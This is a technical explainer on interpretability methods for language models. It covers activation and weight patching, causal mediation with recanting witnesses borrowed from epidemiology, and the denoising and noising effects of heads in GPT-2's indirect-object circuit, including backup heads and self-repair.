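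Replacing the state at the last token of the prompt, where the probe had read b, had almost no effect on the direct answer.

### Why patching an output can't show how the model produced it

Suppose a component receives a and b and writes a value M, which later layers combine with other information to produce the output Y:

M = f(a, b)

Y = g(M, everything else)

A patch at M replaces whatever f would have produced with a stored value, so f has no influence through that site in the patched run. Mueller and colleagues call this a *hard intervention*, one that overrides a variable's own mechanism. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a parallel for Turing machines, in which holding a tape cell at a fixed symbol prevents the machine from rewriting it.

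The stored value came from f in the donor run, but it carries no trace of how f obtained it. Suppose two networks have identical later layers. One adds a and b, the other looks up their sum in a memorised table, and both write the same vector for every pair of numbers. Any patch of that vector will give identical outputs in the two networks, regardless of the choice of donors or the number of prompts. Such patches test g, the later use of the value, and can test it very well.

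To test f, a researcher has to change the component's inputs, let it recompute and look at what it writes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* describes how patching the earlier of two connected sites makes the later one recompute, while patching the later site leaves the earlier one at its original value.

Single-digit numbers give 100 combinations of a and b but only 19 possible sums. If a component writes only the sum, it should produce 19 different outputs, with the same output for 1 + 6, 2 + 5 and 3 + 4. If it copies a and b instead, all 100 outputs should differ. The researcher also needs to check that the component's inputs still distinguish 1 + 6 from 2 + 5, because otherwise the addition happened earlier. In a real network, the component may also write other information, so the researcher should compare only the part of its output that later layers use.

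Many combinations are necessary because a few can fit the wrong rule. With a = 1 and b = 6, both a + b and a · b + 1 equal 7. Even testing all 100 combinations would not distinguish addition from a memorised table. To do that, the researcher would need to test numbers that the table is unlikely to contain or examine the component's inner workings.

Merin's tests for copies and operations follow part of this logic, since they vary the operands and let the network recompute. But they vary the whole prompt and then examine the state at a position, so they show what that state contains, not which component produced it. Stolfo and colleagues credit the MLPs around layer 19 of GPT-J with producing arithmetic results. A direct test of those MLPs would change the operands in their inputs and record each MLP's output.

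### Patching weights instead of activations

*Weight Patching* studies how a component produces a value by replacing the component's parameters, which means replacing f instead of M. The method requires two models with the same architecture, here a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. Both receive the same input. The researcher copies the weights of one attention head or neuron from the trained model into the base model, then runs the base model as usual.

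The study used instructions such as writing everything in capital letters. It first identified a direction in the trained model's activations that represents an instruction, and then measured how far each transplant moved the base model's state towards it:

weight effect = (similarity after the transplant − similarity in the base model) / (similarity in the trained model − similarity in the base model)

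For comparison, the study also copied activations from the trained model into the base model on the same input. In Llama-3.2-3B, copying activations mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights identified neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of those heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them alone recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. This is consistent with early neurons forming a signal about the instruction and the heads collecting and routing it.

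In three Llama models, the study traced the inputs of the 20 most important heads backwards. The neurons it reached overlapped with those from weight patching by 34 to 37 per cent on average, so the two methods found connected parts of the same process.

Weight patching can find only differences between the two models. If the base model already had the parameters for a step, transplanting them would change nothing, however important they were. The score also measures how far a transplant recovers one direction, not what operation a neuron performs. Finding which neurons help produce a signal narrows the search for f, but the researcher would still have to vary the neurons' inputs to determine what they compute.

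### Patching between checkpoints

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tried to separate producing a value from using it by combining halves of two versions of Olmo-3-7B. One version was taken after training on example answers, and the other was the final model, after reinforcement learning. The early layers of one version (the *writer*) produced a state, and the later layers of the other (the *reader*) used it. If training had changed how the model represents a value, states from one version should work less well in the other.

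The value was the carry in long addition. A column with the digits 2 and 3 gives 5 without an incoming carry and 6 with one. Dalton chose pairs of problems in which swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer, and replaced the residual stream at the eight tokens before the model worked out that column. As a control, the reader also received the same writer's state for its own problem, to measure any damage from moving a state between versions.

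The basic patch failed before Dalton could compare versions. Dalton tested it on 64 problems, with writer and reader from the same version, against criteria set in advance. At layer 27, the patch didn't raise the probability of the predicted digit, and the model preferred that digit to the original in only 42.2 per cent of cases. The patch never produced the complete predicted answer.

On 15 pairs from the models' own written reasoning, the patches did favour the predicted digit, multiplying its odds relative to the original digit by about 1.2 to 1.5 (0.21 to 0.38 on a natural-log scale). The effects on the complete answer were smaller, and Dalton treats these results as exploratory because the main test had failed. The effects were similar whichever version supplied the writer or reader, and there was no clear sign that training had changed the code for carries.

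Probes correctly read the incoming carry at the end of the prompt 71 to 74 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for always guessing the more common value. The model may still use this information even though the patches failed. Dalton suggests that the carry may be spread over more tokens and layers, or be encoded nonlinearly. Later layers could also read the recipient's digits from tokens outside the patch and recompute the carry. Until a patch can transfer the carry within one version of the model, a failure to transfer it between versions can't show whether the writer or the reader has changed.

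## Intertwined mediators, and whether their identification problem exists in a network

In Dalton's experiment on carries, the digits may have affected the answer by two routes, one through the patched tokens and one around them. Epidemiologists encounter the same structure when one consequence of a treatment affects both the mediator they are studying and the outcome. The mediators are then intertwined, and in general epidemiologists cannot determine how much of the treatment's effect passes through one of them, however much data they have, even from experiments. The residual stream creates the same structure around a transformer's components, so patching might seem to have the same problem.

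### A side effect that acts on two paths

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) uses the AIDS drug AZT as an example. AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and severe headaches, for which patients take painkillers. In the causal graph, arrows lead from AZT to each side effect and from each side effect to its remedy. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers also have arrows to survival, but headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

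Suppose researchers want to know how much of AZT's effect on survival (Y) passes through antibiotics (the mediator M). Let a stand for taking AZT, a' for not taking it, and L for pneumonia. The total indirect effect is Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')), so the researchers need the outcome for a patient who takes AZT but gets the antibiotics they would have had without it. Both parts of Y(a, M(a')) depend on pneumonia:

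- Without AZT, the patient's pneumonia would be L(a'), and their antibiotics would be M(L(a')).
- With AZT and a fixed amount m of antibiotics, the outcome is Y(a, L(a), m).

Putting the first into the second gives

Y(a, M(a')) = Y(a, L(a), M(L(a')))

Pneumonia must therefore take its treated value, L(a), in its effect on survival and its untreated value, L(a'), in its effect on antibiotics. Someone who gets pneumonia only because of AZT would have to be ill with it but get the prescription of a person without it. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a *recanting witness* because it takes different values on the two paths, like a witness who changes their story.

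Painkillers don't have this problem. Headaches act on survival only through them, so the corresponding expression contains only one value for headaches.

The general criterion applies to the set of paths whose effect a researcher wants to measure. A variable is a recanting witness if the treatment reaches it along one of those paths and it then reaches the outcome both along a path in the set and along one outside it. Avin and colleagues proved that experiments can't identify the effect if there is a recanting witness. Experiments can identify it if there is no recanting witness and no hidden factor influences more than one variable in the graph. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states the criterion as a consistency rule that allows each arrow leaving the treatment to carry only one treatment value. The example breaks this rule because the arrow from AZT to pneumonia would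 have to carry two.

Some effects remain identifiable even with a recanting witness. Suppose doctors also give antibiotics to some AZT patients as a precaution, which adds an arrow from AZT to antibiotics. AZT now affects survival along four paths: directly, through pneumonia only, through antibiotics only, and through pneumonia and then antibiotics. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) switches paths like these from one treatment value to the other, one at a time, which produces five outcomes. Only one of the five requires two values of L. The data can therefore identify the direct effect, the effect through antibiotics only, and the combined effect of the two paths through pneumonia, but not how that combined effect divides between them.

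### Two populations that no trial can tell apart

Avin and colleagues prove their result with two causal models that give the same results in every possible experiment but different values for the effect. To adapt their construction to AZT, suppose there are two populations, each with three equally common types of patient. Doctors give antibiotics to everyone with pneumonia and nobody else, and patients die only if they have pneumonia and get no antibiotics.

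| Type of patient | Population 1: pneumonia without AZT / with AZT | Population 2: pneumonia without AZT / with AZT |
|---|---|---|
| First | yes / no | no / no |
| Second | no / yes | no / yes |
| Third | no / yes | yes / yes |

In both populations, a trial would find pneumonia in one-third of patients without AZT and two-thirds of those with it. If the trial also withheld antibiotics, one-third of the patients without AZT and two-thirds of those with it would die, again in both populations. A trial observes each patient either with AZT or without it, so no trial can show how a patient's two values are paired.

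The indirect effect depends on that pairing. If every patient took AZT but got the antibiotics they would have had without it, those who have pneumonia only because of AZT would die. They make up two-thirds of population 1 and one-third of population 2. Everyone survives with the usual antibiotics, so these fractions are also the total indirect effects on survival.

### The conditions for identifying natural effects

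An effect is identifiable if, under stated assumptions, it equals something that researchers could calculate from the distribution of the observed data. Nguyen and colleagues suggest imagining an infinite sample, to keep this question apart from that of how precise an estimate is. For natural effects, the usual assumptions are these:

- *Consistency*: a person who had exposure a and mediator value m shows the outcome Y(a, m).
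- *Positivity*: the mediator values that matter occur in both exposure groups.
- *No unmeasured confounding*: no unmeasured factor influences two of exposure, mediator and outcome.
- *Cross-world independence*: Y(a, m) is statistically independent of M(a').

Together they allow researchers to calculate the average mixed outcome from ordinary data:

E[Y(a, M(a'))] = Σₘ E[Y | A = a, M = m] · P(M = m | A = a')

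The formula takes the average outcome of exposed people at each mediator value and weights it by how common that value is among unexposed people. Cross-world independence justifies using these group frequencies in place of each person's own M(a'), which nobody can observe in someone who was exposed.

No ordinary experiment can test that assumption, because it relates a person's outcome under one exposure to the same person's mediator under another. In *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, Andrews and Didelez (2020) recall that Robins and Greenland said a test would need a "crossover trial without carryover effects". Researchers would observe a person with the exposure, return everything to its earlier state, and then observe the same person without the exposure.

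A variable like pneumonia generally violates the assumption. L(a) and L(a') both depend on the same patient's constitution, so they are usually related. Because the outcome depends on L(a) and the mediator on L(a'), the outcome and the mediator are then related too. Measuring L doesn't solve the problem. According to *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026), researchers have to adjust for L because it confounds the mediator and the outcome, but adjusting for it also blocks the path from the treatment through L to the mediator, which is part of the indirect effect.

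Cross-world independence can fail even without such a variable. Andrews and Didelez imagine a study of how much knee replacement improves quality of life by increasing walking speed. A hypothetical gene damages natural knees, which slows people down only if they haven't had surgery, and worsens scarring, which lowers quality of life only if they have. The gene doesn't confound walking speed and quality of life within either group, but it links a person's walking speed without surgery to their quality of life with surgery.

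In the worst medically plausible case that Andrews and Didelez simulated with a yes-or-no outcome, the true natural direct effect of surgery was to lower the chance of a good quality of life by 5.5 percentage points. The standard formula gave a fall of 1.7 points. Without the cross-world assumption, the same data were compatible with anything from a fall of 42 points to a rise of 57.

The assumption is sufficient but not necessary. Natural effects are also identifiable if L(a') determines L(a) exactly, since each patient's unobserved value then follows from the observed one. This holds in a linear model with independent errors, where the treatment changes L by the same amount in everyone. Robins and Greenland gave another condition, that Y(a, m) − Y(a', m) is the same for every m. The direct effect then doesn't depend on the mediator, and a trial that fixes the mediator at any value can measure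 it.

### Treating the mediators as one block

Researchers can avoid the conflict by treating pneumonia and antibiotics as a single mediator. The mixed outcome is then the outcome for an AZT patient with both the pneumonia and the antibiotics they would have had without AZT, so L has only one value. According to *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, the direct effect then bypasses every variable grouped into the mediator. The indirect effect goes through at least one of them.

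Treating the variables as a block obscures their separate contributions. In both example populations, everyone survives if their pneumonia and antibiotics match, so the indirect effect through the block is 0. That figure is identifiable and correct, but it doesn't show that many AZT patients would die without their antibiotics.

*Applied causal inference methods for sequential mediators* (Zugna, Popovic and colleagues, 2022) uses data from 4,797 Italian infants to study how a mother's depression or anxiety in pregnancy leads to wheezing in her child. One mediator was a problem at birth (low birth weight, preterm birth or a caesarean section), and a later one was a lower respiratory infection in the first six months. Birth problems may affect both infections and wheezing, so they are in the same position as pneumonia in the AZT graph.

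When the two mediators were treated as one block, the indirect effect was a 5 per cent increase in the prevalence of wheezing, and the direct effect was a 57 per cent increase. Several methods, including a weighting method by VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, gave similar results. The joint estimate doesn't show which mediator matters. Another method, which separates some of the paths, attributed the whole indirect effect to infections. But the confidence interval for the joint indirect effect ran from −5 to 15 per cent, so there may have been no indirect effect to divide between the mediators.

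A block also has to include every recanting witness. Zugna and colleagues note that cross-world independence must hold for the enlarged set of mediators, so an unmeasured recanting witness would bring the problem back.

In a network, the equivalent of a block is a patch that replaces several sites at once. The drawback is greatest for whole-layer patches, like those in TabPFN, because they just repeat the donor run.

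### A transformer's graph has the same shape

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that the residual stream creates a recanting witness for every mediator. An attention head takes as input the stream that enters its layer. A *skip connection* carries the same stream past the head to later layers, and the other heads in the layer also use it as input. If the head is M, the incoming stream is L, because it affects the output both through the head and around it. For an MLP, L is the stream just before the MLP.

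This part of the analogy holds for nearly every component that researchers patch. If patching a network were like running trials on patients, Avin and colleagues' theorem would mean that no experiment could identify the natural effect through a head.

The theorem, however, assumes that experimenters know the results of every possible experiment only as distributions over a population. The background factors that make patients differ remain hidden, so nobody can observe both L(a) and L(a') for the same patient.

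A researcher who patches a network has more information. The weights and the prompt determine every internal state, apart from small rounding differences, and running one prompt doesn't change the weights for the next. Running a prompt twice, with and without the change, is therefore equivalent to the crossover trial without carryover effects. If the patients in the two example populations were prompts, two runs of each would show which population they came from.

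Cross-world independence may still fail across a set of prompt pairs. For example, the two prompts in a pair often share a sentence template, which can affect both L(a) and L(a'). But epidemiologists need the assumption only to replace unobserved mediator values with group frequencies, whereas a patch inserts the actual M(a') for each pair.

The pairing itself still matters. Wu and colleagues stress that both uses of L in a nested outcome must come from the same individual, not from separate draws from the population. If a researcher matched donor and recipient prompts at random, the mixed outcome would be fatal in 4/9 of cases in both example populations, and the difference between them would be lost. (Some of epidemiology's replacements for natural effects use random draws deliberately.)

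### Sending two values along different paths

A researcher can also break the rule of consistency in a network. In *path patching*, the researcher gives one component the donor's version of an earlier state while the rest of the network keeps the recipient's.

Suppose a model answers prompts such as "(2 + 3) · (2 + 3 + 4) =". An early component computes L, the sum of the first two numbers. A later component computes M by adding the third number to L, and the final layers multiply L by M. With 2, 3 and 4, L is 5 and M is 9, so the answer is 45. If the donor has 1, 6 and 3, its L is 7, its M is 10 and its answer is 70. The table shows what happens when only some paths in the recipient run carry the donor's values.

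| Paths with the donor's values | L in the final multiplication | Value of M | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 45 |
| Third number → M → output | 5 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 40 |
| L → M → output | 5 | 7 + 4 = 11 | 55 |
| Everything that enters M (an ordinary patch of M) | 5 | 7 + 3 = 10 | 50 |
| L → output | 7 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 63 |
| Everything that leaves L (an ordinary patch of L) | 7 | 7 + 4 = 11 | 77 |
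| All | 7 | 7 + 3 = 10 | 70 |

The outputs 55, 50 and 63 all require L to be 5 on one path and 7 on another. A researcher can compute each of them exactly in the network, although the corresponding outcomes in a patient would be unidentifiable.

To get 55, the researcher changes only what M reads. Because the residual stream is a sum, the researcher can take the recipient's stream x(a'), subtract what the early component wrote in the recipient run, l(a'), and add what it wrote in the donor run, l(a):

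input to M = x(a') − l(a') + l(a)

M then computes 7 + 4 = 11 from this input. The researcher inserts the 11 into a recipient run whose residual stream still carries 5 to the final layers, and the run outputs 5 · 11 = 55.

Ordinary denoising produces the output 50, which is Y(a', M(a)), or Y(a', L(a'), M(a, L(a))) in full. This is the only outcome in their sequence of five that Le and colleagues found to be unidentifiable, yet patching researchers routinely compute it. The identification failure that epidemiologists describe therefore doesn't carry over to networks in its original form.

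### Which paths an ordinary patch includes

Patching M raises the output from 45 to 50. This increase combines two effects, because the patch brings in the donor's third number as well as its sum. The sum's route through M raises the output by 10, and the third number's route lowers it by 5. The ordinary patch measures only the net increase of 5, which is exact but differs from the sum's effect through M.

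Vaidyanathan and colleagues work out which paths denoising includes in a transformer. Patching an attention head blocks the edges into the stream after attention from the skip connection and from the other heads in the same layer, which keep their recipient values. The effect includes every path into the patched head, however many earlier components it passes through, and every path from the head to the output.

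"Direct effect" is also a broader term than it sounds. It covers every path that bypasses the patched head, and in a deep model those paths may include hundreds of other components and long chains of computation.

Path patching can separate these routes, but the researcher has to decide where each path runs. Other components between the early component and M may also read the sum. If these components keep their recipient values, the experiment measures only the direct connection from the early component to M. If they recompute their outputs from the donor's sum, it measures every route between the two. Both are legitimate effects of L through M, and they can differ in size.

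### How the chosen variables divide the network

In the AZT example, pneumonia and antibiotics are separate before anyone draws a graph. A network's weights fix which calculations take place, but researchers choose how to group them into variables, and the paths depend on that choice. For example, the other heads in a layer belong to the bypass if the mediator is a single head, but not if it is all the heads in that layer together. The bypass also depends on the architecture. In the Pythia models, attention and the MLP in each layer read the same input in parallel, so a head's bypass also includes the MLP of its own layer.

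Components also may not match the quantities the researcher wants to study. Suppose the early component in the example writes both the sum and a copy of the third number. Sending its donor output to M would then change both quantities, even if the researcher patched only that one connection, and the result would be 5 · 10 = 50 instead of 55.

This problem doesn't arise in transformers built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into a transformer's weights. As Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain, Tracr gives each program variable its own part of the residual stream, at right angles to the others. In a trained model, researchers have to find such a division and show that the model uses it.

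The mixed state may also never occur when the model reads ordinary text. In the run that gives 55, the stream carries a sum of 5, but M was calculated from a sum of 7. The toy model simply multiplies, but a trained model might respond to the contradiction differently. Prakash and colleagues found such a case when they changed a pointer without changing its address, and the model could no longer connect the two. A mixed run shows how the network behaves in that state, but its output may be a poor guide to how much the component contributes on normal prompts.

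### What the analogy gets right

Vaidyanathan and colleagues define all the natural effects in a transformer from the outputs of four runs, and don't claim that these effects are impossible to compute. They cite the recanting witness as a reason to suspect that patching a component doesn't isolate that component's own contribution, and the mathematics supports this suspicion.

Robins and Greenland's condition for patients was that Y(a, m) − Y(a', m) is the same for every m. In a network, this condition makes the interaction between the site and its bypass zero, so denoising and noising give the same effect. Linearity makes natural effects identifiable in patients despite a recanting witness. In a network, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if the output depends linearly on the stream the component writes to.

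A recanting witness therefore causes trouble in both settings when the mediator and its bypass interact. Epidemiologists can't get the value they need from any trial, while patching researchers can compute several exact values that differ from each other. In the arithmetic example, denoising M raises the output by 5 (from 45 to 50) and noising it lowers the output by 7 (from 70 to 63), because the sum that bypasses M is 5 in the first case and 7 in the second.

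## How a component's effect depends on the rest of the network

Denoising and noising give different results for a component when its effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this difference in GPT-2 small, on a task whose mechanism researchers had already worked out head by head. Their results show which kinds of component each direction of patching tends to miss.

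### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. It correctly predicts "Mary", the indirect object, as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested it on 100,000 such sentences. The correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the repeated name's, and it was higher in 99.3 per cent of cases.

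They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads that together find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains.

| Heads | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", read from the first and write its position |
| Induction | 4 | Find the same position by another route, using what the Previous Token heads wrote |
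| S-Inhibition | 4 | Bring this information to the last token, where it steers the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | Read from "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Read from the same name but lower its score |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Contribute more to the output when the Name Movers are disabled |

The S-Inhibition heads convey the position of the repeated name more than its identity. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with those from altered sentences. When the altered sentence used different names but repeated the one in the same position, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When it kept the repeated name but reversed the order of the first two names, the difference fell to −0.99, meaning the model gave "John" the higher logit.

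### Two effects from four runs

Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired 1,000 such sentences with contrasting ones that contain three new names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The contrasting sentences have no single right answer because no name repeats.

Here a is the original sentence, a' is the contrasting one, M is a head's output and Y is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Denoising and noising both compare the head's two outputs, but denoising takes the bypass from the contrasting sentence and noising takes it from the original. The difference between the two results is the interaction:

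interaction = [Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))] − [Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')]

The first bracket is the total indirect effect and the second is the pure indirect effect.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove that the size of the interaction can't exceed the product of three quantities: how far the change of prompt moves the head's output, how far it moves the bypass, and the maximum curvature of the later computation. Curvature measures how much the effect of one change depends on another. It is zero if the later layers only add their inputs, but not if they multiply them, as in the (a + b) · c example.

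The limit suggests that denoising and noising should agree best when the two prompts are similar. To test this, the researchers ranked all the heads in a model by denoising effect and again by noising effect, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Task and contrast | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one noun changed from singular to plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
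| Indirect object, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias, one word changed | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year, the starting year changed to 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, three new names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, three new names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year, the starting year changed to 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The order mostly fits the prediction, although 0.603 is low for a one-word contrast. Rank correlation gives every head the same weight, and most heads have almost no effect on a given task, so tiny differences can reorder them. A low correlation doesn't show that the important heads have changed rank. We need the effects of individual heads to tell whether they have.

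Interaction is rare in the artificial transformers on which researchers often test their methods. Of 129 programs compiled with Tracr, 99 had no measurable interaction at any component. A method that works well on these models may therefore fail on a trained one.

### Heads that write the name and heads that select it

The next table gives the average effect of each of eight circuit heads on the logit difference, using the contrast with three new names. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero. Some rows are off by 0.001 because of rounding.

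| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect (denoising) | Interaction | Total indirect effect (noising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L10H10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
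| L3H0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| L4H11 | Previous Token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |

L9H9 has the largest pure effect of all 144 heads, but the interaction cancels most of it, so the head ranks only 12th by total effect. The Name Mover L9H6 falls from 2nd to 142nd, and noising it makes the model favour the right name more.

The nine heads that detect the repeated name (the Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads) show the opposite pattern. Their pure effects are between −0.14 and 0.02, and almost all of their contribution is interaction. All nine rank among the top 26 heads under noising, but only L5H5 does under denoising, in 19th place.

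These are averages over very different cases. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the pure effect across sentence pairs is larger than its average.

These figures suggest that, with these prompts, denoising favours heads that write the answer and misses heads that determine which name it should be. The output of L9H9 on the original sentence already contains "Mary", so inserting it into the run about Alice, Bob and Charlie transfers the answer through a single head and raises the logit of "Mary" directly.

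A Duplicate Token head writes a position instead. If the later heads used that position in the contrasting run, they could at most make the model choose between Alice and Bob, and the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" would not reflect that choice. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give another reason for the small pure effects, which also depends on the choice of contrast. The contrasting sentence has no repeated name for these heads to act on.

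### How the contrasting prompt changes the result

With the original sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a researcher could use any of these contrasts.

| Contrasting sentence | What differs from the original |
|---|---|
| When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to | All the names, and whether any name is repeated |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Which name is the answer, but not its position |
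| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Which name is the answer, and its position |

When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the names, the interaction almost disappeared and the denoising and noising rankings nearly matched. But noising then left all four Induction heads out of the top 26, including L5H5, which it had ranked second with three new names. This is probably because swapping the names throughout, as in the second row, leaves the repeated name in the same position. A head that encodes this position has almost the same output in both runs, so patching it changes little. The agreement between the rankings therefore did not show that either method had found the whole circuit.

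The third contrast should let denoising detect the heads that select the name, because both names occur in both sentences and the answer's position changes. Wang and colleagues patched all four S-Inhibition heads together from donors of this kind, and the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16. The two sentences are of the same type with the answers swapped, so patching in the other direction should work about as well. It would move the difference from about −3.55 to 3.16, which is nearly all of the total effect.

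Denoising can therefore detect these heads with some contrasts. But because both sentences in the third contrast repeat a name, patching between them can't show how the model detects the repetition. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small prompt changes for exploring what each component tracks, and a wide range of prompts for confirming a proposed circuit.

### Backups that take over

Wang and colleagues disabled the three Name Movers they knew of to check whether there were others. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads compensated. The team labelled eight of these heads Backup Name Movers, using a 2 per cent effect as the threshold. Only four of the eight behave much like the original Name Movers.

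*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) relates such cases to an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once and either would have been enough to break it, the breakage is *overdetermined*. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, Suzy's throw *preempts* Billy's. In both cases the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so removing one cause at a time suggests that her throw made no difference.

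The two cases differ under denoising. Suppose components A and B can each produce a behaviour alone, and neither does so on the contrasting prompt.

| Patch | A and B both active | B active only when A fails |
|---|---|---|
| Noising A | No effect | No effect |
| Noising B | No effect | No effect |
| Denoising A | Restores the behaviour | Restores the behaviour |
| Denoising B | Restores the behaviour | No effect |
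| Noising A and B together | Removes the behaviour | Removes the behaviour |

In the right-hand column, B is inactive in the donor run because A is working, so the copied state contains nothing useful. Patching one component at a time, in either direction, therefore misses a completely dormant backup. Mueller recommends combining the two directions, forcing high activations into inactive components, and searching over sets of components where possible.

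In real networks, backup components rarely compensate fully for a lost effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which later components made up for about 70 per cent of the loss, so noising could still detect the remaining 30 per cent or so.

A head with a negative interaction isn't necessarily a backup either. L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 all have negative interactions and resemble Name Movers, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that disabling the three Name Movers changed these heads' noising effects by less than 0.02. L10H2 behaves more like a backup. Its interaction is only −0.07, but its noising effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the Name Movers are disabled.

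MLPs can also compensate for one another. In the task of choosing a later year, disabling one early MLP lowered the score by 0.374 and disabling another lowered it by 0.517. Disabling both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops.

### Why networks compensate

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from *dropout*, a training technique that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports the same kind of compensation in language models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

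In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) disabled single attention heads in several families of models and measured the effect on ordinary text. Compensation for the missing head was widespread but incomplete, and it varied greatly from one token to the next. Possibly 30 per cent of it needed no backup component, because a model rescales its final vector to a standard size before calculating the logits. Removing a head's output tends to shorten that vector, so the rescaling amplifies what remains.

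Another form of compensation occurs without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of the previous layer's output. When they scaled one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. A strictly proportional correction would shrink the pure and total effects equally and produce no interaction, so the two effects can agree even when later layers cancel part of a component's output. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the backups in the indirect-object circuit.

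### Why disabling every head does less damage

More surprisingly, patching more heads can have a smaller effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with those from the contrasting sentence, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The larger patch caused the smaller drop in 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

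The effect of patching two groups together is the sum of their separate effects plus a *cross-interaction* between them. Patching only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44. The drop was 4.75 when only the circuit was patched and 3.68 when both groups were, so the cross-interaction is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or about −2.5. The outside heads help the model choose the right name when the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong one when the circuit is patched.

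The larger patch stops at 3.68 because it reproduces the contrasting run's prediction, which makes 3.68 the total effect. Only attention heads move information between tokens, and both sentences end with the same word, so once every head has its contrasting output, the last token receives exactly what it would in the contrasting run. The patch brings the logit difference close to zero, as expected for a sentence that mentions neither Mary nor John. Patching only the circuit creates a mixed state, in which the outside heads still respond to the original names and make the model favour "John".

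### Searching for backups after removing the primary heads

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for backup heads by measuring each head's effect in the intact model and again after disabling a known set of primary heads. They rank the heads by how much the effect grows. They also prove that measuring single components in an intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing.

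When Gong and colleagues disabled the three Name Movers, a randomly chosen Backup Name Mover ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 67 per cent. When they disabled other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent, so the result depends on which heads are disabled, not just on how badly the model is disrupted.

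Disabling the Name Movers while holding the identified backup heads at their normal outputs kept those heads from taking over, and the model's preference for the right name fell sharply. The main limitation of this method is that a researcher must already know which heads are primary.

### Pinning the components downstream

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, propose a remedy that prevents backups from responding in the first place. While they patch a set of components M, they hold some later components W at the values from the unpatched run. They call the pinned components *witnesses*, a term from the theory of actual causation, which studies what caused a particular event. For noising, the effect becomes

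Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'), W(a))

In the story of the two rocks, this means asking whether the bottle would have survived if Suzy hadn't thrown her rock and Billy's rock still never hit the bottle. It would have, so Suzy's throw now counts as a cause.

Pinning reverses the order of the two groups in the indirect-object circuit.

| Group | Ordinary noising effect | Effect with pinning |
|---|---|---|
| Name Movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
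| Backup Name Movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones for single heads because they come from whole groups of heads and from a different contrast, which replaces only the second "John" with a third name.

Pinning also blocks routes that the model normally uses. A Duplicate Token head writes at the second "John", and only later attention heads can carry that information to the last token. If a researcher pinned all those later heads, the Duplicate Token head's effect would be close to zero, although the model relies on it. Pinning everything is therefore biased towards heads that write directly to the output, as is denoising with three new names.

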